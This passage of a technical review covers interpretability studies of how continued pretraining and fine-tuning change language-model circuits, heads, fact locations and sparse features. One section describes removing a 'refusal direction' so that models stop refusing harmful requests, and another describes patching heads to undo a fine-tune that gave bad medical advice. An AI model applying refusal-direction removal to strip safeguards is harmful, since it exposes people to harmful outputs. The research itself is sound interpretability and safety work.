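Ou and colleagues also measured how concentrated the importance was. With $P(e)$ for an edge's share of the circuit's total importance, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e).$$

Four equally important edges have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one edge has 85% of the importance and the others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.59. Entropy fell throughout training, so importance became more concentrated in a few edges. The fall was quick at first and then slowed. Ou and colleagues interpret this change of pace as a shift from a formation phase, when the circuit takes shape, to an optimization phase, when the same circuit becomes more effective. The learning rate was constant, so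 it can't explain the slowdown. But many training curves flatten gradually, and a turning point on such a curve needn't mark two distinct phases.

A test in GPT-2 Small gives better evidence for the shift. Ou and colleagues took the circuits (sets of edges) selected at four points: the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end. They imposed each circuit on every checkpoint, keeping that checkpoint's own weights. None of the four circuits improved during the formation phase. All of them improved later, but by the end the two from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than the two from before it. The choice of edges therefore mattered, but much of the learning happened within edges already in the circuit.

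The heads changed as well. Mover heads attend to the person's name and extract details about that person. Relation heads attend to words such as "works for the company of" and favour plausible answers, such as company names in general. To classify a head, Ou and colleagues calculated the ratio of its direct effect on the answer through the name to its effect through the relation. They called it a mover head if the ratio was above 10, a relation head if it was below 0.1, and a mixture head if it was in between.

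Mover heads were almost absent at first and became more common during the formation phase, while relation heads became rarer. Both changes happened mainly in the middle and later layers and stopped around the turning point. This would make sense if the models first output any plausible company and then learned which one belonged to each person. However, a small change in a head's effects can move it across the threshold between categories. A head with effects of 1.1 through the name and 0.1 through the relation is a mover head, but it becomes a mixture head if its effect through the relation rises to 0.12.

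Ou and colleagues describe the process as running from deep to shallow. First the middle and later layers learn to extract details, and then the lower layers build richer representations of each person. The evidence for extraction is fairly direct, because the middle and later layers gained mover heads and active edges. The role of the lower layers is more of an inference. After the turning point, recall kept improving although the circuit hardly changed, and the correct answer became readable from the middle and later layers. Better representations in the lower layers would explain this, but so would changes in what the existing mover heads pass on. Restoring the lower layers to their weights from the turning point would help separate these explanations.

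### Related facts and completely new ones

The models learned details about celebrities more easily than details about invented people. This was true of the circuits and the full models, both when they predicted the biographies and when they answered questions. Ou and colleagues concluded that models acquire new knowledge more efficiently when it relates to what they already know.

The names may explain some of the advantage. Ou and colleagues invented names by randomly combining first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so many of the invented people share parts of their names. Celebrities' names are more distinctive, and a model that can already tell people apart has less to learn. The advantage is more surprising because some of the details invented for celebrities, such as birth dates, must contradict what the model already knows. Giving invented people equally distinctive names,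 or first teaching the models a few facts about them, would test whether existing knowledge itself causes the advantage.

Circuits found with rare facts worked about as well on common facts as circuits found with common facts did. Both kinds of circuit did poorly on rare facts. The models therefore seem to use similar circuits for both, and to fail on rare facts mainly because they represent those facts poorly. A map of important components could look almost the same for a fact that a model knows well and one that it barely knows.

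More CPT can change the circuits again. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a new set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuits' edges changed. If 60% of a circuit's 8,000 edges were new, its Jaccard index with the old circuit would be 0.25. This is well below the 0.67 that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits from bootstrap samples for a different task in the same model, so noise probably doesn't account for most of the change. Regularly mixing in some of the original biographies reduced forgetting and reactivated parts of the old circuit.

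### Location and time course

The two studies' findings about the middle of the network seem to conflict. Tran and colleagues found that the hub kept its abilities through CPT, while Ou and colleagues saw new mover heads appear in the middle and later layers. The difference may come from what the models had to learn. Learning a second language can give a model access to knowledge and skills it already has, but an invented person's employer is new information that the model must both store and learn to retrieve.

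The studies also divide networks differently. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so some of its "middle and later" layers may correspond to the output layers that adapt in a larger model. A layer can also become part of a circuit without any change to its weights. Replacing the middle layers of Ou and colleagues' models with those of the base models would make the two results comparable. If the models could then no longer recall the biographies but kept their general abilities, the middle layers would hold new facts that an ordinary layer-swapping test could miss.

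Only Ou and colleagues' experiment gives a detailed time course, with turning points between 10% and 28% of the way through training. Some evidence suggests that the early part of language CPT is also important. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that leaving English out of the training mixture caused a strong shift in the weights and harmed the development of abilities in the new language. Including English in only the first 10% of steps prevented the harm. Averaging the weights over the course of training, which limits how far they move, also removed the need for English. How well the hub survives may therefore depend partly on the data mixture, and comparing only the base and final models can't show when the important changes happened.

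Tran and colleagues compared base models with CPT models, and Ou and colleagues used only next-token prediction on biographies. Neither study included an SFT model for comparison, so their results can't show that SFT would change different layers or heads than CPT does.

*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) found a related layer pattern after SFT. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a base model, each for a different language, and compared the weight changes layer by layer. The changes were more alike in the middle layers than in the outer ones, as measured by the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes and by the share of their total squared size that lay along a single direction. Outer layers can thus become more language-specific under SFT too. The middle layers may still have changed a great deal, but in similar ways for every language.

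Ou and colleagues' biographies of invented people would suit a direct comparison of CPT and SFT. One copy of a model could train on the biographies and another on questions and answers containing the same facts, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Testing both copies with unfinished sentences as well as questions would keep the test format from favouring either one.

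## Task heads before and after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning could make a model better at a task by adding new attention heads to the computation or by strengthening the heads the model already uses for it. In an early study from 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues compared the attention map of each head in BERT before and after fine-tuning and found that the last layers changed most. Later researchers added causal tests to such comparisons.

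### The same circuit in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about things mentioned in a text. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct 14% of the time.

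One study compared Llama-7B, the base model, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same problems with all its weights trainable. None of the three was trained with reinforcement learning.

To find the heads that Llama-7B uses, Prakash and colleagues applied path patching in several rounds. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on. The translation preprint stopped after the first round. In Llama-7B, the search found four groups, which work in this order:

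1. Structure Reader heads collect information about each box where the text first mentions it.
2. Position Detector heads, at the box label in the final sentence, pick up the position of the correct object in the list.
3. Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token.
4. Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

The search gave 90 heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1% left a circuit of 72. To test this circuit, the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads and left every MLP layer intact. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model.

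| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The base model's circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic models it does better than the full Llama-7B model.

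The last column overstates how complete the old circuit is, because most of the accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Goat-7B gained 16 points over Llama-7B, and 7 of them (44%) remain when only the 72 heads are kept. In FLoat-7B, 6 of 16 remain. More than half of the improvement therefore depends on other heads. The part that remains could also come from changes to the MLP layers, which were all kept.

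When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B separately, they found circuits of 175 heads each, which contained nearly all of the original 72. Because the circuits differ so much in size, their Jaccard index with the original can't exceed 0.41, even if the fine-tuned models still use every original head. Some of the growth may come from the search itself. Pruning only removes heads, so the searches in the fine-tuned models must have started with at least 175 candidates, compared with 90 in Llama-7B.

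The researchers also tested whether the heads kept their roles. In one test, they copied the activity of selected heads from a prompt whose answer was the third object into a prompt about different objects. If the heads carry position, the model should give the third object in the second list. About 70% of the Position Detector and Position Transmitter heads in Llama-7B carried position in this sense. The same heads also carried position in the fine-tuned models, about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B and better in FLoat-7B. Value Fetcher heads also kept their role but passed on the correct object more reliably, improving by about 20% in Goat-7B.

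### Copying activity between models

To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. The method runs two models on the same prompt and replaces a head's output in one with its output in the other:

$$a_h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \leftarrow a_h^{\mathrm{tuned}}(x).$$

This can work only if both models represent information in similar ways. If fine-tuning had moved the representation of "apple" to a different direction in the residual stream, the later layers of Llama-7B would process it incorrectly. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a shared representation is plausible but not guaranteed.

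Copying the Value Fetcher outputs from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. Copying the Position Transmitter outputs also raised its accuracy substantially. The base and fine-tuned models therefore represent this information in compatible ways, even though fine-tuning updated all of FLoat-7B's weights.

The result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning improved the Value Fetcher heads. Their output is nearly the answer, so copying it also copies the benefit of any improvement earlier in the network. The gain from the Position Transmitter heads suggests that some of the improvement happened earlier. The copied heads also came from the larger circuits, so they may include heads outside the original 72. Resetting only the Value Fetcher heads in Goat-7B to their old weights would be a more direct test. If accuracy stayed at 82%, the changes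 to those heads' own weights would be unnecessary for that accuracy.

In August 2026, a researcher used the same kind of patching in an exploratory attempt to undo the effects of fine-tuning. Other researchers had trained a LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give bad medical advice. The researcher copied the activity of 17 of the 784 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same questions.

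| Model, 36 medical questions | Safe answers | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

On a multiple-choice version of the task, copying the 17 heads moved the score towards safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 randomly chosen components. But it also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, so the heads probably affect more than medical advice. In a similar model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

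The evidence doesn't show that heads can restore safe answers but can't remove them. The researcher described the effect as one-way, but tested the reverse effect with a different method, which added a single direction to the original model, taken from the average difference between the two models' activity. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. The researcher lists copying the bad model's heads into the original as a test that could still change the conclusion.

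It is also unclear whether the 17 heads' weights changed. The researcher says that the training method adjusts MLP matrices, in which case the heads would have behaved differently only because their inputs had changed. But the search began by keeping the 200 components, out of 1,008, whose weights had changed most. Since 224 of the 1,008 were slices of MLP blocks, attention heads would hardly have passed this filter if only the MLP matrices had changed.

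The researcher advises treating the numbers as worked examples rather than measurements. The experiments used one random seed, another language model judged the answers, and both models were fine-tuned with LoRA on a narrow topic. The method may not work after full fine-tuning, which could change the models' representations more. Both models were already instruct models before this fine-tuning, so the results apply to further fine-tuning of a chat model, not to the initial fine-tuning of a base model.

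### Heads that represent the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* also found much continuity between three base models and their instruct versions. It identifies lexical task heads, whose outputs can be decoded into words that describe the task. The method multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix and lists the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head counts for a task if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of those ten tokens is on a list of task words.

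In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 gives words such as "cities" when the answer to the prompt is a capital and "companies" when it is the maker of a product. Head 3 in layer 24 gives "French", "German" or "Spanish", depending on the requested language, much as one would expect of a language head in translation.

The comparison covers the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 17 simple tasks. The lexical task heads in each pair of models largely overlapped, and patching them had similar effects on accuracy. But the instruct models had more of these heads on most tasks.

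The additional heads may have had the same role before fine-tuning. If a head gives the word "city" on 8% of prompts about capitals in the base model and on 12% in the instruct model, it passes the 10% threshold only in the instruct model. The model just uses it slightly more often. Changes to the unembedding matrix could also add heads to the count, because the same head output would then decode to different words.

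In other experiments on the instruct models, prompts that led to correct answers had more active lexical task heads, with larger outputs, than prompts that failed. The researchers then scaled up the heads' average activity from successful prompts and copied it into failed ones. This corrected some of the answers and made the heads that retrieve answers favour the correct word more strongly. An instruct model could therefore outperform its base model just by activating the same heads more reliably. The study doesn't test this explanation, though, and the instruct models had other training after SFT.

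These heads are only one way models represent tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they overlapped little with the 20 leading function vector heads, which earlier researchers had identified by their causal effect on the model's output for prompts with worked examples. One group could therefore stay stable while the other changes.

### Influence measured from gradients

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) puts more emphasis on change. It measures the influence of every head before and after SFT in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B, using seven datasets that cover mathematics, code, and reasoning about everyday situations and science.

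Their score multiplies each attention weight $a_{i,j}$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Added up over positions and averaged over $N$ examples, it is

$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial a_{i,j}} .$$

A head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors $x_j W_V W_O$, so the inner sum can be simplified. With $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$,

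$$\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i,j}} = \sum_i g_i \cdot \mathrm{head}(x)_i .$$

Apart from its sign, this is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the head's output were zero. The score therefore reflects changes in the value and output matrices, even though its calculation starts from attention weights. Unlike the translation preprint's version of path patching, it includes effects through later heads and at every position. But it doesn't use a contrasting prompt, so a head can score highly for something unrelated to the task, such as producing grammatical text.

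The researchers used three statistics to summarise how evenly influence was spread across heads. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all heads have equal influence and close to 1 if one head has nearly all of it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The third statistic, kurtosis, is high when there are a few extreme values.

| Model | Gini, before and after | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
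|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95.4 → 39.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241.0 → 130.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 50.7 → 24.2 |

All three statistics fell in every model, so influence became more evenly spread across heads, although a few still had much more than the rest. This would fit the larger circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT increases the activation of heads, but the statistics can't show this because none of them changes if every head's influence doubles. Suppose four heads have influences of 7, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. Doubling the influence of the three weak heads lowers it to 0.29, and so does halving the influence of the strong one. The fall after SFT could therefore mean that weaker heads gained influence or that the leading heads lost it.

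Another complication is that the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. For a one-token answer with only one plausible competitor, this gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. If SFT raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, a head's score falls to a fifth of its old size even if its effect on the logits is the same. On a single prompt, this scales all heads equally and leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. But in an average over many prompts, those the model still gets wrong now get more weight, and the model may rely on different heads for them. Repeating the analysis with the logit difference in place of the loss would avoid this problem.

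After SFT, the influence scores for different tasks were also less correlated, and the tasks formed two groups, one for mathematics and code and another for reasoning about text. These results are better evidence than the Gini coefficient that SFT's effects depend on the task. They also explain how the researchers can describe the change as selective even though influence became more even overall.

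They then tried to predict the changes for SGSM, in which the model solves school mathematics problems by writing code. A weighted sum of the changes for a mathematics dataset and a code dataset explained 97% of the variance across heads. This pair fit better than other pairs of datasets, as expected if the task combines the two skills. But fine-tuning on almost any dataset might change some heads in the same way, which would produce a good fit even if the task didn't combine the skills. Subtracting the average change over all datasets first would remove this common part.

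As a practical test, Zhao and colleagues used the patterns to choose extra training data for mathematics questions in Chinese. The resulting models scored 3 to 6 points higher than models trained on random mixtures of data. With only 258 test questions, the standard error of a single score is about 3 points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

Influence changed fastest in the first steps of SFT, at a learning rate of only $10^{-6}$. The researchers compared checkpoints with the base model using correlation and average squared difference. A small amount of fine-tuning can evidently change these scores. However, the comparison has no noise floor, and the effect of the loss would be strongest at the start, when the model quickly becomes more confident about the answer format.

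### Predicting which weights will matter

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) make the strongest claim of change. They write that, for tasks new to a model, the neurons that seem important before SFT differ drastically from those that control the task afterwards. By "neuron" they mean a single entry in a weight matrix, not a unit of an MLP block. They mainly aim to predict the important weights in advance, so that training can be limited to them.

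Most of their evidence is indirect. They trained only 20% of the weights in Mistral-7B and compared several ways of choosing those weights. The table gives accuracy on a logic test and on arithmetic.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Most important 20% before SFT | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Most important 20% after a brief trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
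| Most important 20% in the predicted model | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On the logic test, choosing weights by their importance before SFT worked no better than choosing them at random. On arithmetic it helped, but much less than the prediction did. (They also tested language understanding, but those scores are exactly ten points higher in this comparison than in the main results for the same method, so one of the two tables must be wrong.)

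The best weights to train needn't be the most important ones after training. A head that already works well may be essential to the task but need no further training. Training all the weights gave poor results, which also suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to some conditions. The differences were smaller when the researchers used LoRA and gave more trainable capacity to more important matrices. Arithmetic accuracy was 76.4% when they allocated capacity at random, 83.5% when they used importance before SFT, and 100% when they used predicted importance.

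The trial run is particularly hard to interpret. It made one pass over 1% of the data, compared with three passes in full training, and used 1% of the normal learning rate. With the same batch size, the learning rates over the trial run add up to about 1/30,000 of the sum for full training. The model can hardly have developed a new mechanism in so little training, yet ranking the weights after this run raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2%. The ranking before SFT may therefore have been very sensitive to small changes. Comparing rankings from two halves of the data would show how much of the difference was noise.

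Chen and colleagues also report more direct evidence that importance before SFT is an imperfect guide to importance afterwards, at least on the tasks they tested. The circuits they predicted were closer to those in a fully fine-tuned model than were the circuits they found in the original model or after the trial run.

These findings can be consistent with the entity-tracking results because the models differed in how well they could do their tasks before fine-tuning. Llama-7B could already solve 66% of the box problems, so it had a working circuit that fine-tuning could improve. A model that can't do a task at all may have no circuit for it, and its importance scores may be little more than noise. A large difference in those scores after SFT would then show that the model had learned the task, but not that SFT had moved an existing mechanism to other weights.

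### How a head's importance can grow

The mathematics of the prediction also helps to explain how a head can keep its role but become more important. For a component whose activity is a single number, attribution patching estimates importance with the same product as plain EAP,

$$I = d\,g,$$

where $d$ is the difference in activity between the two prompts and $g$ is the gradient. If training changes the two factors by $\Delta d$ and $\Delta g$, importance changes by

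$$\Delta I = g\,\Delta d + d\,\Delta g + \Delta d\,\Delta g .$$

The first term is the effect of the component passing on a stronger signal, and the second is the effect of later parts of the network responding more strongly to the same signal. Suppose a head starts with $d = 2$ and $g = 1$. Its importance rises from 2 to 4 if training doubles either factor, and the score alone can't show which one changed.

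Changes in importance are harder to predict for a component that starts with $d = 0$ and $g = 0$. If training raises $d$ to 2 and $g$ to 1.5, the component's importance rises from 0 to 3, but a linear estimate of the change from the base model would be zero because the first two terms are zero. A head can therefore look irrelevant before SFT and matter afterwards.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by averaging the rate of change at the start of training and at an estimated endpoint. In the example, suppose both factors grow steadily as training progress $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Importance is then $3t^2$, and its rate of change is 0 at the start and 6 at the end. The average, 3, equals the final importance. In practice, they estimate the endpoint by extending the weight change from the trial run in a straight line, and they average the results over ten different distances. The prediction can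 fail if full training soon moves the weights in a different direction.

Attention maps, patching between models and rewinding can help separate the possible causes of a change in a head's importance. The table covers the case where training has changed only one thing that affects the head.

| What training changed | Attention map | Importance score | Copying the head's output into the base model | Rewinding the head's weights |
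|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query or key matrix | changes | usually changes | has an effect | has an effect |
| Value or output matrix | stays the same | usually changes | has an effect | has an effect |
| The head's inputs | may change | usually changes | has an effect | has no effect |
| How later layers respond | stays the same | usually changes | has no effect | has no effect |

In real models, several of these changes probably happen together. The last row can't fully explain the entity-tracking results, because copying head outputs into Llama-7B improved the model's performance. Without rewinding, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the heads' own weights and how much from better inputs.

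The overlap between the sets of top heads before and after fine-tuning does not reflect most changes in the heads' importance, so overlap can be high even when importance changes a lot.

Counting changed weights is even less useful for identifying the heads whose roles changed, because fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B it examined, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. This differs from Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, so the contrast between the two kinds of fine-tuning doesn't hold for all models.

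Patching between models could also clarify why SFT improved translation while the map of important heads looked almost the same. Researchers could run the base and SFT models on the same sentences and copy the crucial heads' outputs from the SFT model into the base model. If translation improved, those heads' outputs would be more useful for translation after SFT, despite their similar importance scores. Resetting the same heads in the SFT model to their base weights would show whether that improvement depended on changes to the heads themselves.

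## Stored facts, refusal and sparse features after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can rely on the same attention heads as its base model and still represent information differently. Du and colleagues looked for such differences and concluded that fine-tuning barely changed where models store facts or how they represent truth, but did change how they represent refusal. The neurons that regulate confidence were largely the same before and after fine-tuning, so they don't explain why fine-tuned models differ from base models in confidence.

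The main models were the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. There was no CPT model, so the results can show what SFT preserves but not whether CPT would preserve less.

### Where models keep facts

The test for facts uses pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model reads four labelled examples and then the statement, and completes "This statement is:" with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Du and colleagues patched one residual-stream state at a time from the true statement's run into the false one's, then recorded

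$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}.$$

A high value means the copied state carries information that decides the answer. The researchers averaged $M$ over up to 487 pairs per dataset, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and set everything in the lower half of that range to zero. The states that mattered were consistently at the subject, the object and the last token.

In the Llama models, the base model's map had correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 with both the SFT and instruct models' maps across seven datasets. In the Mistral models, the correlations were at least 0.97 on all but one dataset. On that dataset, the SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements, and patching can't locate a fact if the model gets the answer wrong to begin with. The SFT map was closer to the base map than the instruct map was in five of the seven Llama datasets, but further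 away in all six usable Mistral datasets, so there is no sign that the later stages of training consistently moved the facts further.

The test probably produces some of the similarity. If a subject is one token long, replacing its state before the first layer turns the false statement into the true one, and any model that knows the fact will respond. Replacing the last token's state after the last layer supplies the finished answer. The maps can differ mainly in the layers between, where the information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. Comparing Llama with Mistral would give a useful baseline, since both have 32 layers and the prompts about cities have the same token pattern in both. Despite these high correlations, single locations differed by up to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1.

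A location in this test is also a layer and a token position. Two models could have the same map even if different heads or MLP neurons wrote the information at each location.

States copied from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but states copied the other way often failed. Du and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and also develops new ones. In the entity-tracking experiments, by contrast, outputs copied from selected heads of fine-tuned models worked well in Llama-7B. Those experiments copied only head outputs, whereas a whole residual-stream state also contains everything else that fine-tuning has changed by that layer.

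Du and colleagues also tested facts that appeared in the SFT data, using GPT-4o to extract 100 of them from the Tulu mixture. The correlation for the Llama SFT model was again 0.997. But these facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, must already have been stored in the base model, so the result can't be compared with the experiments in which models learned made-up biographies through CPT.

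### A shared direction for truth

Earlier researchers had found that a model's activations differ in a consistent direction between true and false statements. Du and colleagues estimated this direction as a difference of averages,

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\mathrm{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\mathrm{false}}} h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the residual-stream state at the last token of statement $s$. For Llama they used layer 12. They then classified new statements by the product $h(s)\cdot t$, estimating the direction on five datasets and testing it on a sixth.

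The base model's direction worked about as well in the fine-tuned models as their own directions did. In the SFT model, it classified 78% to 99% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset. It was at most 0.4 percentage points worse than the SFT model's own direction and up to 2.2 points better. In the instruct model, it ranged from 2.3 points worse than that model's own direction to 3.8 points better.

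Good classification shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Du and colleagues therefore added the direction to the activations to make the model accept false statements, or subtracted it to make the model reject true ones. With $P$ for the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ on false statements and $\tilde{P}$ for the same average after the intervention, the effect is

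$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}.$$

For example, if the average rises from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. In the SFT model, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.92, always within 0.02 of the effect of the SFT model's own direction. In the instruct model, the two effects were within 0.04 of each other. The later layers of both models therefore still respond to the base model's direction.

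This evidence for SFT-only models comes only from Llama. Du and colleagues left out the Mistral SFT model because it did about as well as random guessing on these datasets. The Mistral instruct model gave results similar to Llama's.

### A different direction for refusal

Refusal is the property that changed most. Du and colleagues estimated a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding it to the activations should make a model refuse harmless requests. Removing it should stop the model refusing harmful ones. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one, removal replaces each activation $h$ with

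$$h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top h .$$

They tested 100 requests of each kind and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".

| Llama-3.1-8B model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | no intervention | 99% | 1% |
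| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

SFT raised refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 99% without any reinforcement learning. The SFT model's refusal direction also worked quite well in the instruct model, although different organisations had fine-tuned the two models on different data. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two and hardly affected the instruct model.

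Adding the base model's direction to the SFT model is an exception, because it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the base model itself did. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model prone to refusing and that the instruct model's preference training makes it less so. The difference in SFT data could also explain the result.

Refusal directions are also harder to compare fairly than truth directions. A base model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests gives a poor estimate of a refusal direction, because the difference between its average activations may mostly represent harmful topics. The researchers also used official chat formats for the fine-tuned models but wrote a simple format for the base model. They then chose the layer and token that worked best for each model. The chosen token was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from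 the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. Some of the low similarity could therefore come from comparing different positions in different formats. Estimating all three directions at the same token of an identical prompt would test this.

Results from other model families were mixed. In Gemma-2-9B's instruct model, removing the base model's direction left refusals of harmful requests at 87%, while removing the instruct model's own direction ended them. But in a small Qwen model, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing its own direction. Du and colleagues describe the transfer as unsuccessful in both families, but in Qwen it failed only when the direction was added.

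They also cite earlier work in which an instruct model's refusal direction made its base model refuse. So a base model's later layers can already turn such a signal into a refusal, and fine-tuning may mostly have changed the earlier layers so that harmful requests produce it.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Fine-tuned models also assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do. One possible cause is a change in entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing which token ranks first. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, and this vector has almost the same effect on every token's logit, so the ranking stays the same. But because the residual stream is now larger, the final rescaling step shrinks all the logits. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, halving both lowers the top token's probability from 0.88 to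 0.73.

Du and colleagues identified these neurons from the weights of the last MLP layer. With $w$ for a neuron's output vector and $u_v$ for the unembedding vector of token $v$, they computed

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{u_v \cdot w}{\|u_v\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

This variance is low when the neuron affects all tokens similarly. The ten selected neurons had the lowest variance among the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors.

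| Models compared | Entropy neurons in common, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and SFT | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, base and SFT | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, base and instruct | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, base and instruct | 9 |

The weights of the shared neurons were also very similar, so Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the method selects neurons by their output weights alone. Fine-tuning typically changes weights only slightly, so the method would select nearly the same neurons before and after it in most models. But the same ten neurons could be twice as active after SFT, and so shrink the logits more, if their input weights or earlier layers changed. Measuring their activations, or replacing them with the base model's, would show whether these neurons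 contribute to the difference.

### Similar activations, different features

Whether SFT appears to change a model's representations can depend on the measure used. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared activations before and after SFT. The raw activation vectors pointed in almost the same direction, but the differences were much larger when the same vectors were expressed as sparse features.

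A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this rewriting. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An SAE tries to separate these features by describing each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For an activation $h$, the SAEs in Chopra's study compute

$$u = (h - b_{\mathrm{dec}})W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

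Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction this feature contributes. The thresholds $\tau_i$ keep most features at zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few features active.

Chopra applied further SFT to four copies of the released instruct version of Gemma 3 1B, a chat model. Each copy was trained on a different task with 2,000 examples, except the one for tool use, which had 50. Google had already published SAEs trained on the instruct version's activations, which are vectors of 1,152 numbers. These SAEs have up to 262,144 features. Chopra kept them fixed and applied them to activations from before and after fine-tuning, on up to 100 test examples per task.

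| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, SAE features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
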